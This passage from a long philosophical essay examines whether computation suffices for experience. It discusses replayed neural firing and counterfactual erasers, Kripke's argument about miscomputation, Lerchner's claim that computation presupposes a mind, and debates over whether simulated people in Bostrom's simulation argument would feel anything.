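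The counterfactual condition stops this sequence at the first replay. Each neuron fires at the recorded times whatever the others do, so the brain no longer performs its usual computation. Maudlin had already made this point about Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), the source of the thought experiment. A computationalist can therefore avoid concluding that the scattered brain still has the experience, but must accept that identical firing can come with different experiences.

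Gidon and colleagues also ask what existing theories imply. Under integrated information theory, the participant loses the experience at the first replay, because the neurons no longer influence one another. Under theories that link experience to the brain's electromagnetic field, the loss comes at the surgery, which changes the field. Global workspace theory holds that a conscious brain broadcasts information widely, and Gidon and colleagues find nothing in it that rules out experience at any stage. But the theory may rule out experience during the replay. If broadcasting means that activity in one area affects activity elsewhere, the replay prevents it, even though the recorded pattern looks the same.

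One argument compares the brain with the heart. Replaying the recorded activity of every heart muscle cell would pump blood even if the cells no longer influenced one another. By analogy, replaying the recorded activity of every neuron should produce the same experience even if the neurons no longer influenced one another. A computationalist can answer that pumping requires only the right movements, whereas computing also requires the right responses. But this answer assumes that experience is more like computing than pumping, which is the point in dispute.

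The question could eventually have practical consequences. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already make some blind people see spots of light and colours. If experience requires neurons to influence one another, directly controlling more and more of them with electrodes might at some point weaken vision instead of improving it.

### A monitor that never intervenes

The first replay changes something physical, since the equipment takes control of the neurons. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) remove this difference in *Does neural computation feel like something?* They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light activates both inputs and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one input and makes only one neuron fire. They use the network only as a stand-in for whatever computation a computationalist favours, and don't suggest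 that five neurons can see green.

They recorded the neurons' response to a green light and played it back with an amplifier that compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only to correct a difference. With a red light, the amplifier supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired. With a green light, it had nothing to correct and injected no current, so the neurons influenced one another just as they would have with the amplifier switched off.

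Switching on the amplifier nevertheless changed what would have happened with a red light. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that it alters the computation by preventing the network from reaching states it could otherwise have reached, and that the size of the change depends on the proportion of states lost. If experience depends on the computation, the amplifier can diminish or abolish experience without affecting the neurons. The simulation confirms that such a device is possible, but whether it would affect experience remains a matter of argument.

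Mallah considers an almost identical device, a monitor that would force a computer back to a fixed sequence if the computer departed from it. Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats its corrections as inputs, which happen to change nothing in this run. The rest of the machine keeps its normal responses and performs its normal computation, so the experience continues. This seems right for computers in general. For example, a calculator is still adding when someone stands ready to press a wrong key but never does.

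The same treatment would work for the pieces of metal in Olympia's gears, which could interfere but never do. It doesn't restore the bare arm's computation, because without the copies of Klara, nothing would respond correctly to another tape.

For partial failures, Mallah describes "derail-able" computations, which proceed normally for some inputs and halt for others, as when certain states would blow a fuse. Such a computation may be close enough to the complete one to produce the same experience. This gives a plausible answer when one of Olympia's backups is jammed, but it needs a limit. The arm with catches on the troughs is also derail-able, because it stops at the first unexpected water level, and it halts for every tape except one that matches at every trough. In an earlier paper, *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), Mallah says that replaying a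 movie fails because nothing checks for derailment at each step, but the catches do check. Mallah warns against treating trivial computations as close to complex ones, but gives only an example and no general test.

Mallah's argument also depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. Gidon and colleagues count the amplifier as part of the machine because it changes which transitions are possible, while Mallah would count it as part of the surroundings. Both descriptions fit the same events, so a computationalist needs a reason to prefer one that doesn't depend on the conclusion they want.

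### Could experience depend on what didn't happen?

The most direct reply to Maudlin is to reject the supervenience claim and accept that experience depends partly on dispositions. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, summarises the opposing intuition that consciousness presumably depends only on what actually happens, whereas computation depends on what could have happened.

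An experience is an event, but some events and activities depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a night guard and a person with insomnia sit in identical chairs and make the same movements until morning. Only the guard has been guarding the building, because only the guard would have stopped a burglar. The example shows that an activity can depend on unused dispositions, but not that pain is such an activity. We decide whether someone is guarding by considering their role, whereas a person in pain seems to feel it whatever role the pain plays.

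Mallah tries to make dispositions seem less mysterious by pointing out that idle components still obey the laws of physics. Opposing forces on a part can cancel out, so the part will move if one of them changes. The same is true of a gear that has nothing to do with the program, so this doesn't explain why some idle parts should affect an experience such as a toothache and others should not.

Proponents of integrated information theory, like computationalists, reject Maudlin's premise. As Gidon and colleagues explain, the theory measures what a system's parts could do to one another, and allows a brain to be highly conscious while all its neurons are silent. On this theory, too, the inactive amplifier greatly reduces consciousness.

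Rejecting the premise would change what researchers can infer from brain recordings. Maudlin imagines researchers who make two recordings of a brain, find every neuron firing in the same pattern, and infer that the person had the same experience both times. But between the recordings, the brain may have lost a synaptic connection that had played no part in the activity. A computationalist who accepts the counterfactual condition then can't be certain that the researchers are right. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, the abstract of a talk responding to Bishop, accepts the consequence that if computationalism is true, researchers who look for the basis of an experience only in what the brain is doing at the time will not find it.

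## Who or what decides which computation an imperfect machine performs?

The counterfactual condition concerns what a machine would have done with other inputs, and any real machine would sometimes have gone wrong. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the sum of 60 million and 60 million, so its full pattern of responses isn't quite addition. People still say that it adds, and they treat the exceptions as errors or limits. The American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what justifies this, since nothing in a machine's physical behaviour seems to distinguish what it does from what it is supposed to do.

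### An adder that drops a carry

Suppose a small adder takes two numbers from 0 to 3, each as two binary digits, and the wire that should carry a 1 out of the right-hand column is stuck at 0. That column produces a carry only when both numbers are odd, so in those cases the answer is 2 too small.

| Inputs | Adder's output | Sum | "Drop-sum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
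| 3 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The last column shows the drop-sum, which equals a + b − 2 if a and b are both odd, and a + b otherwise. The adder gives the right sum for 12 of the 16 possible pairs of inputs and the right drop-sum for all 16. Is it adding badly or computing drop-sums perfectly?

If we look for the closest match, the net-effect definition favours drop-sums, and the same thing happens with every faulty machine that responds consistently. Let g be the function that pairs each input with whatever the machine gives for it. Then g(Π(x)) = Π(F(x)) for every x, so

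|Π(F(x)) − g(Π(x))| = 0.

If the fault is intermittent, perhaps because the wire fails only when the chip is hot, we can treat temperature as another input and again find a computation that the machine matches exactly. A rule that always chose the target computation with the smallest error would therefore imply that machines never make mistakes. We can use the tolerance ε to identify errors only after something else has determined the target.

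Without a standard for which computation a machine should perform, a theory of computation cannot account for miscomputation, a machine's failure to produce the result its computation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computer that malfunctions while running a program for a function f. On a purely causal account, the computer has simply computed a different function. Gualtiero Piccinini, commenting on *The Importance of Miscomputation* (2015), wrote that any adequate account of computation should accommodate the several forms of miscomputation.

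### Kripke's argument

Kripke put the argument into a long footnote in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets it out from a transcript of one of the lectures. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, for instance in a program that the brain runs. Suppose someone works out 13 times 14 in their head. What makes this multiplying? Kripke considers three answers in turn:

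1. The brain's program gives the product of any two numbers. But a brain has limited memory, and no machine with a fixed number of states can multiply numbers of every length. Such a machine can add them, one column at a time, because it only has to remember whether to carry a 1. To multiply longer and longer numbers, it would have to carry larger and larger amounts.
2. The brain is an imperfect version of a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. But an imperfect machine's outputs also fit other functions. Burgess calls one of them "nultiplication". It gives the product for numbers below some N, and 0 otherwise. If N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever enter a number that shows the difference.
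3. The brain would give the product if it didn't malfunction. But whether something malfunctions depends on which program it is supposed to run. For a machine that is meant to nultiply, 0 is the correct answer for a large enough number, and the product would be a malfunction.

The third reply, which is central to the argument, is that a machine malfunctions only as an implementation of a particular program, under a particular mapping. "This machine is malfunctioning" mentions neither, so it seems to describe the machine on its own, as "this machine is hot" does. Once we have specified the program and the mapping, physics may determine whether the machine is malfunctioning, but it doesn't determine which program and mapping to specify.

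Kripke's book raises a similar puzzle about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes his example of someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and who now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Unlike a calculator, the person can tell us what they meant, but the sceptic can also question what the words in that answer mean.

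In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) applies Kripke's argument to ordinary computers. Buechner had published a detailed exposition of Kripke's lectures in 2011. At every step of a run, an observer can treat the physical event as normal for one function or as a breakdown in computing another. With one kind of breakdown, the number of possible interpretations doubles at each step and passes a million after 20 steps. Buechner argues that the difficulty is not just a lack of evidence about what a computer is doing.

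An obvious reply is that a brain multiplies because multiplication is the simplest function close to its answers. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that relying on people's sense of what is simple could be circular. Burgess considers a stronger version but finds it hard to believe. It draws on the work of the philosopher David Lewis and holds that some functions are more natural than others, whatever people think. A diamond cutter's taps are imprecise, but the crystal still splits along one of its own planes. Similarly, a brain's imperfect answers might be close enough to multiplication, a natural function, for multiplication to be what the brain computes.

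For a computationalist about experience, an advantage of Lewis's approach is that it needs no designer or user. It also handles nultiplication well, because that function looks contrived. The faulty adder is harder, because addition is more natural than drop-sums but matches only 12 of the 16 cases. Something would have to determine how much accuracy to trade for naturalness, which raises the problem of tolerance again.

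### Intentions and normal conditions

For machines that people build, the usual standard is what the designer intended. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, notes that an electronic calculator is supposed to perform certain operations, so it can work properly or fail to. If the engineer meant the adder to add, it makes four mistakes. Kripke accepts that we normally talk about computers this way, but points out that the argument concerns a physical object considered on its own, as if it had fallen from the sky. No human designed the brain, and Burgess adds that even if a god had, we would need to know what the god intended.

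The standard isn't entirely clear for computers either. Buechner asks which of a computer's users may stipulate its function, and what they would have to know to do so. Suppose a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus, so the computer returns 0 when given 2 and 2. Fresco and Primiero count design errors like this as miscomputations. Dewhurst replies that someone else's mistake can't make a machine in good physical order miscompute.

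A designer's intentions are an even less plausible basis for experience. Suppose two engineers build physically identical adders, both with the same stuck carry. One wanted correct sums, so her device is faulty, while the other wanted sums that omit that carry, so his works perfectly. The two devices would respond alike in every situation. If the intended computation determined experience, they could still have different experiences because their designers had wanted different things.

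Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, tries to explain which function a device computes without appealing to intentions. Kripke's charge was that the standard account is circular, because we have to ignore a device's breakdowns to find out what it computes, and have to know what it computes to recognise a breakdown. Stabler argues that adding a reference to normal operating conditions, which he considers a small and natural change, breaks the circle. On his account, a device computes a function if the laws of nature ensure that it would give the function's values for as long as those conditions hold.

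An engineer can state a device's normal conditions without mentioning errors, for example as a chip temperature between 0 and 70 degrees. If a carry wire sticks only above 85 degrees, the adder computes sums in one range and drop-sums in the other, and both descriptions are objectively true. But the cooler range is normal because the manufacturer specified it on the data sheet, not because of any law of nature. If the wire is stuck at every temperature, the device counts as adding only if the normal conditions include an intact wire, and "intact" seems to mean "as it should be".

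We might define a brain's normal conditions as the usual ones, with a temperature of about 37 degrees and enough oxygen, which avoids relying on a manufacturer. But people also have experiences in unusual conditions, and a fever can make a headache worse. A theory of experience has to cover what a feverish brain is doing as well as what it would do if it were healthy.

### Biological function

Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) defines a computing mechanism by its function, which is to generate output strings from input strings. A part can have a function that it fails to carry out, as a diseased heart fails to pump properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advantage of such mechanistic accounts is that they imply that a malfunctioning computer that was supposed to compute f failed to compute f, or at least failed to complete the computation correctly, rather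 than succeeded in computing something else.

In Piccinini's later work, a mechanism's function depends on what it contributes to a goal. Roughly, the goal for an organism is survival, and the goal for an artefact is whatever its designer or user wants. On this view, a brain has a standard of correctness that nobody chose. If a circuit helps an animal survive by detecting edges, it makes an error when it misses an edge.

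One weakness, Burgess points out, is that "function" can mean either a natural activity or an intended purpose. Hearts pump blood, and animals with efficient hearts leave more offspring, but on Burgess's view evolution doesn't make pumping what hearts are *for*. Piccinini can answer that a contribution to survival is a fact whatever we call it. Even so, survival doesn't select a single function. No animal will ever face a problem on which multiplication and nultiplication differ, so an animal will survive equally well whichever its brain computes. The same is true of two computations that differ only slightly in ordinary cases, if the difference never affects what the animal does.

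Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, argues that mechanistic accounts have concentrated on what a broken machine should be computing and neglected what it *is* computing. A calculator with a dead battery fails, but it doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing. Tucker compares two devices of the same type, which should both treat anything up to 3 volts as one digit and anything above 5 volts as another. The working device does so, but in the damaged one, voltages up to 6 have one effect and voltages above 8 have another. Each device receives 6 volts on both inputs and puts out 3 volts.

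If proper function determines which digits the voltages represent, both devices have turned two 1s into a 0, and the description leaves out what is wrong with the damaged one. If each device's own responses determine the digits, the working device has turned two 1s into a 0, while the damaged one has turned two 0s into a 0. This description includes the fault, which is that the damaged device treats 6 volts as a 0. Tucker concludes that a device's internal organisation determines what it computes, and that outside facts, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, determine what it should compute. The adder with the stuck wire computes drop-sums when it should be adding. A brain circuit with a lesion can miscompute in the same way.

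Tucker's answer is probably the best one for a computationalist about experience. If pain depends on what a brain actually computes, then what the brain was designed or evolved to compute doesn't affect whether anyone is in pain. But on this view more things compute, and Tucker accepts that solar systems may be among them. For people who dislike this result, Tucker offers a variant in which a system needs a purpose to compute at all, although the purpose doesn't affect which computation it performs. Applied to experience, the variant would again make two identical objects differ, since one could have a purpose and the other none.

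Tucker's answer also leaves part of Kripke's problem unsolved. To simplify the discussion, Tucker assumes that a device always does what its organisation disposes it to do. The faulty adder fits this assumption because its stuck wire changes its organisation. But suppose a sound adder gives one wrong answer because random thermal noise in its circuits flips a digit. We would like to say that the device is still organised as an adder and that the noise interfered with it. The same circuits produce both the noise and the correct answers, though, so someone could equally say that the device is organised to add nearly always and to give something else occasionally. To attribute the wrong answer to interference, we need a standard for deciding which of the device's tendencies belong to its computation.

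### What the states represent and who uses them

On semantic accounts, which Shagrir and others defend, only states that represent something can be computational states. One of Shagrir's examples, which Tucker also discusses, is a device that responds differently to three ranges of voltage. It gives a low output if both inputs are low, a high output if both are high, and a middling output otherwise:

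| Inputs | Output | Dividing at 5 volts | Dividing at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V and 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 V and 7 V | 4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V and 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V and 7 V | 7 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The same device can be an AND gate if the division between 0 and 1 is set at 5 volts and an OR gate if it is set at 2.5 volts. The physics doesn't change, and neither mapping is as contrived as the ones that make a rock compute. On a semantic account, the device is an AND gate if its states represent the values that the 5-volt division assigns them. What a state represents can also determine whether it is correct, since an output that represents the total of a bill is wrong if the actual total is different.

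Whether this works for a brain depends on where the content comes from. If it comes partly from the surroundings, identical brains can differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by "twater", a different substance that seems the same. On externalist theories, the same internal symbol stands for water in one system and twater in the other, so the systems are in different computational states. If experience depends on these states, thirst might feel different in two identical brains. Other philosophers treat content as a useful way of describing a system rather than a real property of it, but a useful description can't determine whether anyone is in pain. And if a state's content came from how it feels to its subject, computation would presuppose the experience it was supposed to explain.

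The computational entity that Horsman's group requires doesn't have to be conscious, so a brain doesn't need an inner observer to read its results. The rest of the body could do the encoding and decoding, with the eyes turning light into signals and the muscles turning signals into movement. But a muscle reacts to a mistaken signal in the same way as to a correct one. The body's needs might still make some movements mistakes, but this explanation relies on biological function and has the same problems.

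One could conclude that there is no computation to identify. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, which defends the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, accepts that scientists can study nervous systems with computational models but finds it problematic to add that nervous systems literally compute. If they don't, computationalism about human experience is false. Kripke applied the argument about machines mainly to belief and meaning. He had less use for it with sensations because he thought functionalism about pain was implausible from the start, and he compared getting a sensation out of a functional role to getting water out of a stone.

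### Lerchner's argument that computation presupposes experience

In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who was writing in a personal capacity, argued that only a being with experiences can supply the missing standard. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the usual definition of implementation and reasons as follows:

1. A physical system implements a computation through a mapping from its physical states to abstract states.
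2. The abstract states are concepts, such as "red" or "pain". An agent forms the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common, so concepts exist only in beings that have experiences.
3. At the scale of chips and cells, physical quantities vary continuously. A transistor may settle at a stable voltage, which Lerchner calls discretisation. But physics doesn't assign stable voltages to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. Lerchner calls that step alphabetisation.
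4. An agent with experiences, the "mapmaker", therefore has to provide the concepts and assign physical states to them.
5. Computation thus presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

Computationalists think that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner instead thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program. He concludes that even highly capable AI would be a tool without experiences.

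Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support this conclusion and trace its history from Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that a map is not the territory through Searle and others. They also compare Lerchner with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that we can describe a complex system at several levels, each of which includes some features and leaves out others. Floridi's point is about how to study systems. Lerchner further claims that being able to describe a system computationally doesn't show that the system is computational in itself.

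### Objections and replies

The mechanistic account is an obvious rival to Lerchner's view, because it tries to define digits by what a mechanism does, without reference to meaning. Lerchner replies with the example of a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. The series could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages determines which, so Lerchner concludes that a mapmaker has to choose.

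The example is weaker than it looks. Take a tune that goes C, C, D, with the same voltage for both Cs. Played backwards, the tune is D, C, C, so that voltage would have to stand for D at the first step and C at the second, which no fixed mapping allows. The voltages could stand for share prices of 10, 10 and 12, but that changes only the labels, not the pattern. Tucker's account allows for this by leaving open which voltages are 0s and which are 1s. Tucker regards that as a merit because the labels are partly conventional.

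*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* gives a related reply to arbitrary mappings. A mapping counts only if the system is physically organised to update the mapped variables, so that changing one from outside has the effects the computation specifies. Bishop and Nasuto, like Percy, think that even with such requirements, someone must still choose the states, the system's boundary and the interpretation. These choices do affect the description, but it doesn't follow that each choice is arbitrary, or that the facts it picks out depend on the person choosing.

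Another objection to Lerchner's second premise is that some programs sort data into groups without any labels from people, and so seem to form categories without experience. Lerchner answers that such a group is only a dense region in a mathematical space, and becomes a concept of redness only if an experience of red ties its members together. Critics object that this assumes the conclusion by making experience part of the definition of a concept. They seem right when the argument is used against computationalists, who deny that the states of a computation have to be concepts in this sense. For example, anyone can relabel the two states of the lamp's automaton without knowing what light looks like.

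Lerchner also considers machines that don't seem to use symbols. People often describe the numbers in artificial neural networks as continuous, but a digital chip stores each number in one of a finite number of forms. Lerchner argues that a chip with truly continuous signals would make no difference, because someone who treats a charge as an output has already interpreted it, and that a robot body would make no difference either. A robot's sensors turn heat or light into voltages, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into digits, so the program still works only on symbols that somebody else defined.

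Lerchner argues that no inner reader interprets the mapmaker's own brain, because the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. This avoids an endless series of interpreters but creates a difficulty for the third premise. If metabolism can sort the environment into categories without an earlier mapmaker, then some physical processes draw their own distinctions, and Lerchner must explain why the gates of a chip can't. The paper's explanation is that organisms have experiences because of their physical constitution, whereas nothing justifies assuming that a chip running a program has any, but a computationalist would dispute this.

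### Does the mapping need a mind?

Lerchner's conclusion follows only if nothing computes until somebody makes the mapping. If it is enough that a suitable mapping exists and could be described, a system can compute before anyone describes the mapping. Describing it takes concepts, and perhaps experience, but so does drawing a map of a coast, and the coast exists before anyone draws it. In that case, we can't tell from the order in which people came to describe computations whether the processes they describe can produce experience.

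Lerchner accepts that a chip's gates separate high and low voltages without an observer, but could insist that this isn't computation until someone assigns symbols to the voltages. A computationalist can then drop the word "computation" and say that experience depends on a system's organisation, meaning which states it distinguishes and how they lead to one another. None of Lerchner's premises shows that such an organisation requires a mind.

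Lerchner also argues that the causal workings of a computation don't supervene on the machine's physics. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. However, supervenience requires only that every computational difference involves a physical one, so it allows physical differences that don't affect the computation. Similarly, people in a crowd can change places without changing its size, but its size can't change unless someone arrives or leaves.

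A narrower problem remains, which Lerchner and Kripke both raise. A computationalist has to say which organisation a brain has without appealing to anyone's purposes. Shagrir's device with three voltage ranges suggests a way to do this. Somebody has to choose between describing the device as AND and as OR because both descriptions simplify it, but the full table, with all three ranges, includes every distinction that the device's outputs depend on and requires no such choice. If experience depended on tables like this, it would not require a mapmaker. But the strength and timing of a neuron's incoming signals can vary continuously, so a neuron may have no complete table short of a full physical description.

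## Is a simulated experience an experience?

Suppose scientists worked out a brain's organisation and ran a simulation of it on a computer. The simulated person would sometimes complain of headaches, and the simulation argument depends on whether anyone would feel them. In that argument, which Bostrom set out in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), at least one of three claims is true:

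1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to gain vastly more computing power.
2. Almost none of those that do survive want to run many simulations of their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument relies on simulated people being observers like us. Bostrom therefore assumes that copying the structure of a brain's computational processes in sufficient detail, for instance at every synapse, is enough for experience. He presents this as a widely accepted view and doesn't argue for it. He estimates that simulating a brain might take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating the mental history of humankind between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations in total. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second.

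These figures don't show that simulated people would feel anything, and neither does the claim that a computer could predict everything a person does. Conscious Entities (2014) reports that Mark O'Brien's case for computationalism assumes that naturalism is true, so that minds belong to the natural world, and that a computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as we like. Both assumptions apply equally to storms, and simulated storms don't make anyone wet, so a computationalist has to explain why experience is different.

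### Two spheres

In *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke defines a simulator as a physical device that helps an observer learn about the states and behaviour of a hypothetical physical system. A perfect simulator can give the correct answer, according to some mathematical model of physics, to any question about any region of simulated space and time. dfranke restates Bostrom's premise as the claim that any perfect simulator of a conscious being has the same experiences as that being.

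The post's main example is a universe containing only two spheres that orbit each other under Newton's law of gravity. An ordinary PC can simulate it because there is an exact formula for the motion of two bodies. If each sphere has the mass of Jupiter and they are a million kilometres apart, the program will calculate a force of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ newtons between them. But running the program doesn't increase the PC's gravitational pull on its user. To produce the calculated force, the PC would have to contain two enormous spheres, and people would no longer call it a simulator.

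dfranke concludes that reasoning about a physical phenomenon is different from causing it. If experience is a physical phenomenon, a machine could work out exactly what someone was feeling without feeling it. If experience requires a soul instead, there is no reason to expect a machine to have one.

John Searle made a similar comparison in 1980, observing that a simulated rainstorm doesn't drench anyone and a simulated fire doesn't burn the neighbourhood down. Searle was writing mainly about understanding, whereas dfranke is willing to call a search engine intelligent and limits the objection to experience. Lerchner also holds that computers can only simulate consciousness, but argues this on the grounds that computation needs a mapmaker.

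Under the restated premise, a perfect simulator only has to give correct answers. With the formula, for example, the PC can work out where the spheres will be in a thousand years without working out where they will be in between. A large enough version of Block's lookup table would also qualify, but it wouldn't meet Bostrom's requirement that a machine copy the structure of the brain's processes. In this respect the restated premise is stronger than Bostrom's, because it attributes experience to machines that his leaves out, so a computationalist can reject it and keep Bostrom's. dfranke describes it as much weaker than Bostrom's because a perfect simulator must be able to answer questions about every synapse.

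The comparison with gravity is still somewhat persuasive after this correction, because a PC that calculated the orbit second by second, with separate memory cells for each sphere, would produce no more gravity than one that used the formula.

### Gravity inside the simulation

Several readers replied that dfranke should have looked for the gravity inside the simulation. If a programmer adds a moon to the simulated universe, the moon will move towards the spheres. One reader called the computer's universe the parent and the simulated universe the child. On this view, each universe has its own gravity, which acts only within that universe. A simulated black hole doesn't swallow the computer, just as turning a computer upside down during a game of SimCity doesn't make the simulated citizens fall into the sky.

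Another reader objected that a universe of two spheres is simple enough for someone to calculate in their head. The equations determine the moon's path even if nobody writes them down. If being governed by the equations is enough for real gravity, then every mathematically possible universe has real gravity, even if no computer simulates it.

The reader who proposed the moon example suggested that events have to be causally connected to be real. Someone can imagine a leprechaun throwing a ball into the air and then imagine the ball staying up, but the imagined throw doesn't cause the ball to stay there. In a running program, the moon's stored position at one step helps cause its stored position at the next.

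This is a good reason to treat a running simulation differently from an equation nobody has used. But saying that the child universe has gravity may mean only that some stored numbers change the way real distances change under gravity. Bostrom's premise requires more, because he counts simulated people together with biological ones. A simulated person's pain therefore has to be pain in the ordinary sense, not just a number that plays the same role as pain.

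### Sums, poems and sugar

Some simulations produce the real thing. If a program simulates a calculator multiplying 1,234 by 5,678, the result, 7,006,652, is the actual product.

One reader replaced "qualia" with "really good poems" in dfranke's argument. A sonnet can be written in pencil, carved in stone or spelled out in smoke, so it isn't tied to one material as gravity is tied to mass. It isn't supernatural either. A simulated poet who composed a good sonnet would have composed a real one. dfranke answered that reading the sonnet is a different experience in each medium, which is true, but the sonnet is the same. The example shows that dfranke's choice between physical phenomena and souls omits a possibility, although it doesn't show that experience resembles a sonnet.

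dfranke also asked why sharing a computation with a brain should matter more than sharing any other abstract property. Two apples have the same number as the two hemispheres of a brain, but nobody would survive having their hemispheres replaced with apples. A reader replied that a replacement part has to do the same job as the original, including exchanging the right signals with the nerves of the spinal cord. This explains why a patient with a suitable replacement would go on walking and talking. It leaves open whether the patient would go on feeling.

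One reader of *Eight questions for computationalists* quoted the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who said that a computer can simulate the reactions of photosynthesis but won't produce any sugar. Another cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that consciousness is more like arithmetic, where a correct result is just as good from any source. A third objected that this assumes what is in dispute. The second reader agreed, but argued that intelligence is like arithmetic, since a simulated engineer who designs an aeroplane has really designed one. If consciousness is what an intelligent algorithm feels like from the inside, it should not depend on the material either, but someone who sides with Pigliucci will reject that premise.

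A reader of *We are not living in a simulation* who leaned towards the arithmetic comparison called this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis" and expected it to continue until somebody explained how brains produce experience. Examples also can't settle the matter because experience is hard to test for. We can check for gravity with a scale and check a product by multiplying again, but to check for experience we mostly have to ask, and an accurate simulation of a person will answer "yes" whether or not it feels anything.

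### Organisational invariance

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers proposes a general test for when a simulation has the property it simulates. The test uses a system's causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts regardless of what they are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

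Most properties depend on more than causal topology. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the system would eventually stop breaking down food. A hurricane needs wind. A simulation can have the same causal topology as any of these systems without flying, digesting food or being a hurricane.

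Chalmers argues that mental properties pass the test. Properties such as learning and perception are defined by what they do, so anything with the right organisation has them. Chalmers doesn't think experience can be defined this way, so he relies on a separate thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a brain's neurons. If that argument fails, the test makes the dispute more precise without resolving it, since dfranke can say that experience fails the test, as flying and digestion do.

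The test also limits which machines qualify. Chalmers claims only that an appropriately designed simulation has the causal topology of a brain. A lookup table doesn't have it, but a very odd machine might. Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with each connection standing for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. Chalmers thinks the brain gets that power from its pattern of causes. In his own version, a demon moves slips of paper that represent neurons, and any experience belongs to the whole system and not to the demon, even if the demon has memorised the slips and does the work in its head.

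In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) replies to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it, just as it can't implement the causal structure of a furnace. Part of the disagreement is about what "causal structure" includes. In a simulated furnace, one stored number rises because another did, which matches the pattern of a flame heating water. The computer has the furnace's causal structure if that means only the pattern, but not if it includes the heat. The comparison would count against Chalmers only if feeling were more like the heat than like the pattern, and Harnad doesn't claim to know how either one produces feeling. He says that explaining how and why we feel would remain a hard, perhaps insoluble, problem even if feeling depends on more than computation.

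### The spark plugs

dfranke describes a machine that would have experiences if synaptic activity were all that mattered. A conventional computer works out when each synapse in a human brain would discharge. A cable connects the computer to millions of tiny spark plugs in the shape of a brain, one for each dendrite (a branch on which a neuron receives signals), and the computer fires them at the right times. According to dfranke, the array would have human-like experiences, and the computer would not have them if it only worked out which plugs should fire.

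The sparks don't seem to add anything. The computer fires every spark plug, so none influences another. In this respect the array is like the replayed brain that Gidon and colleagues imagined. The computer's transistors also switch as it calculates each discharge, so dfranke needs a physical property that the sparks have and the transistors lack. dfranke suspects that the array is too crude to work. But copying every particle would be more detail than necessary, since otherwise a 0.01-degree change in room temperature would transform people's mental states. The right level of detail must be somewhere in between, but the post doesn't specify it.

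One reader pointed out that nothing travels back along the cable. If someone asked the simulated person to describe the colour red, the computer would give the same answer with the spark plugs disconnected, so the experience would have no effect on the description. dfranke replied that the computer can predict what a spark would do without producing one, just as we can predict that a dropped ball will fall.

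That reply creates a difficulty for another part of the post, where dfranke argues that we aren't simulated people with the wrong experiences. Someone who feels hot on a scorching day goes indoors and can explain why. If a chip produced some unrelated experience instead, which dfranke calls feeling purple, the person wouldn't be able to explain why they had gone in. dfranke said that a simulation in which people felt one thing and behaved as if they felt another would go haywire. But a perfect simulation of this person would go indoors and say "I was too hot", because the original would, so the wrong experience wouldn't disrupt its behaviour.

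Readers developed this into one of the best arguments for Bostrom's premise. A simulated philosopher would write papers about the feel of red for the same functional reasons as the original. If it had no experiences, its papers would describe experiences in detail even though no experience had played a part in producing them. If that is possible, it is unclear why we should think our own experiences have anything to do with what we say about them.

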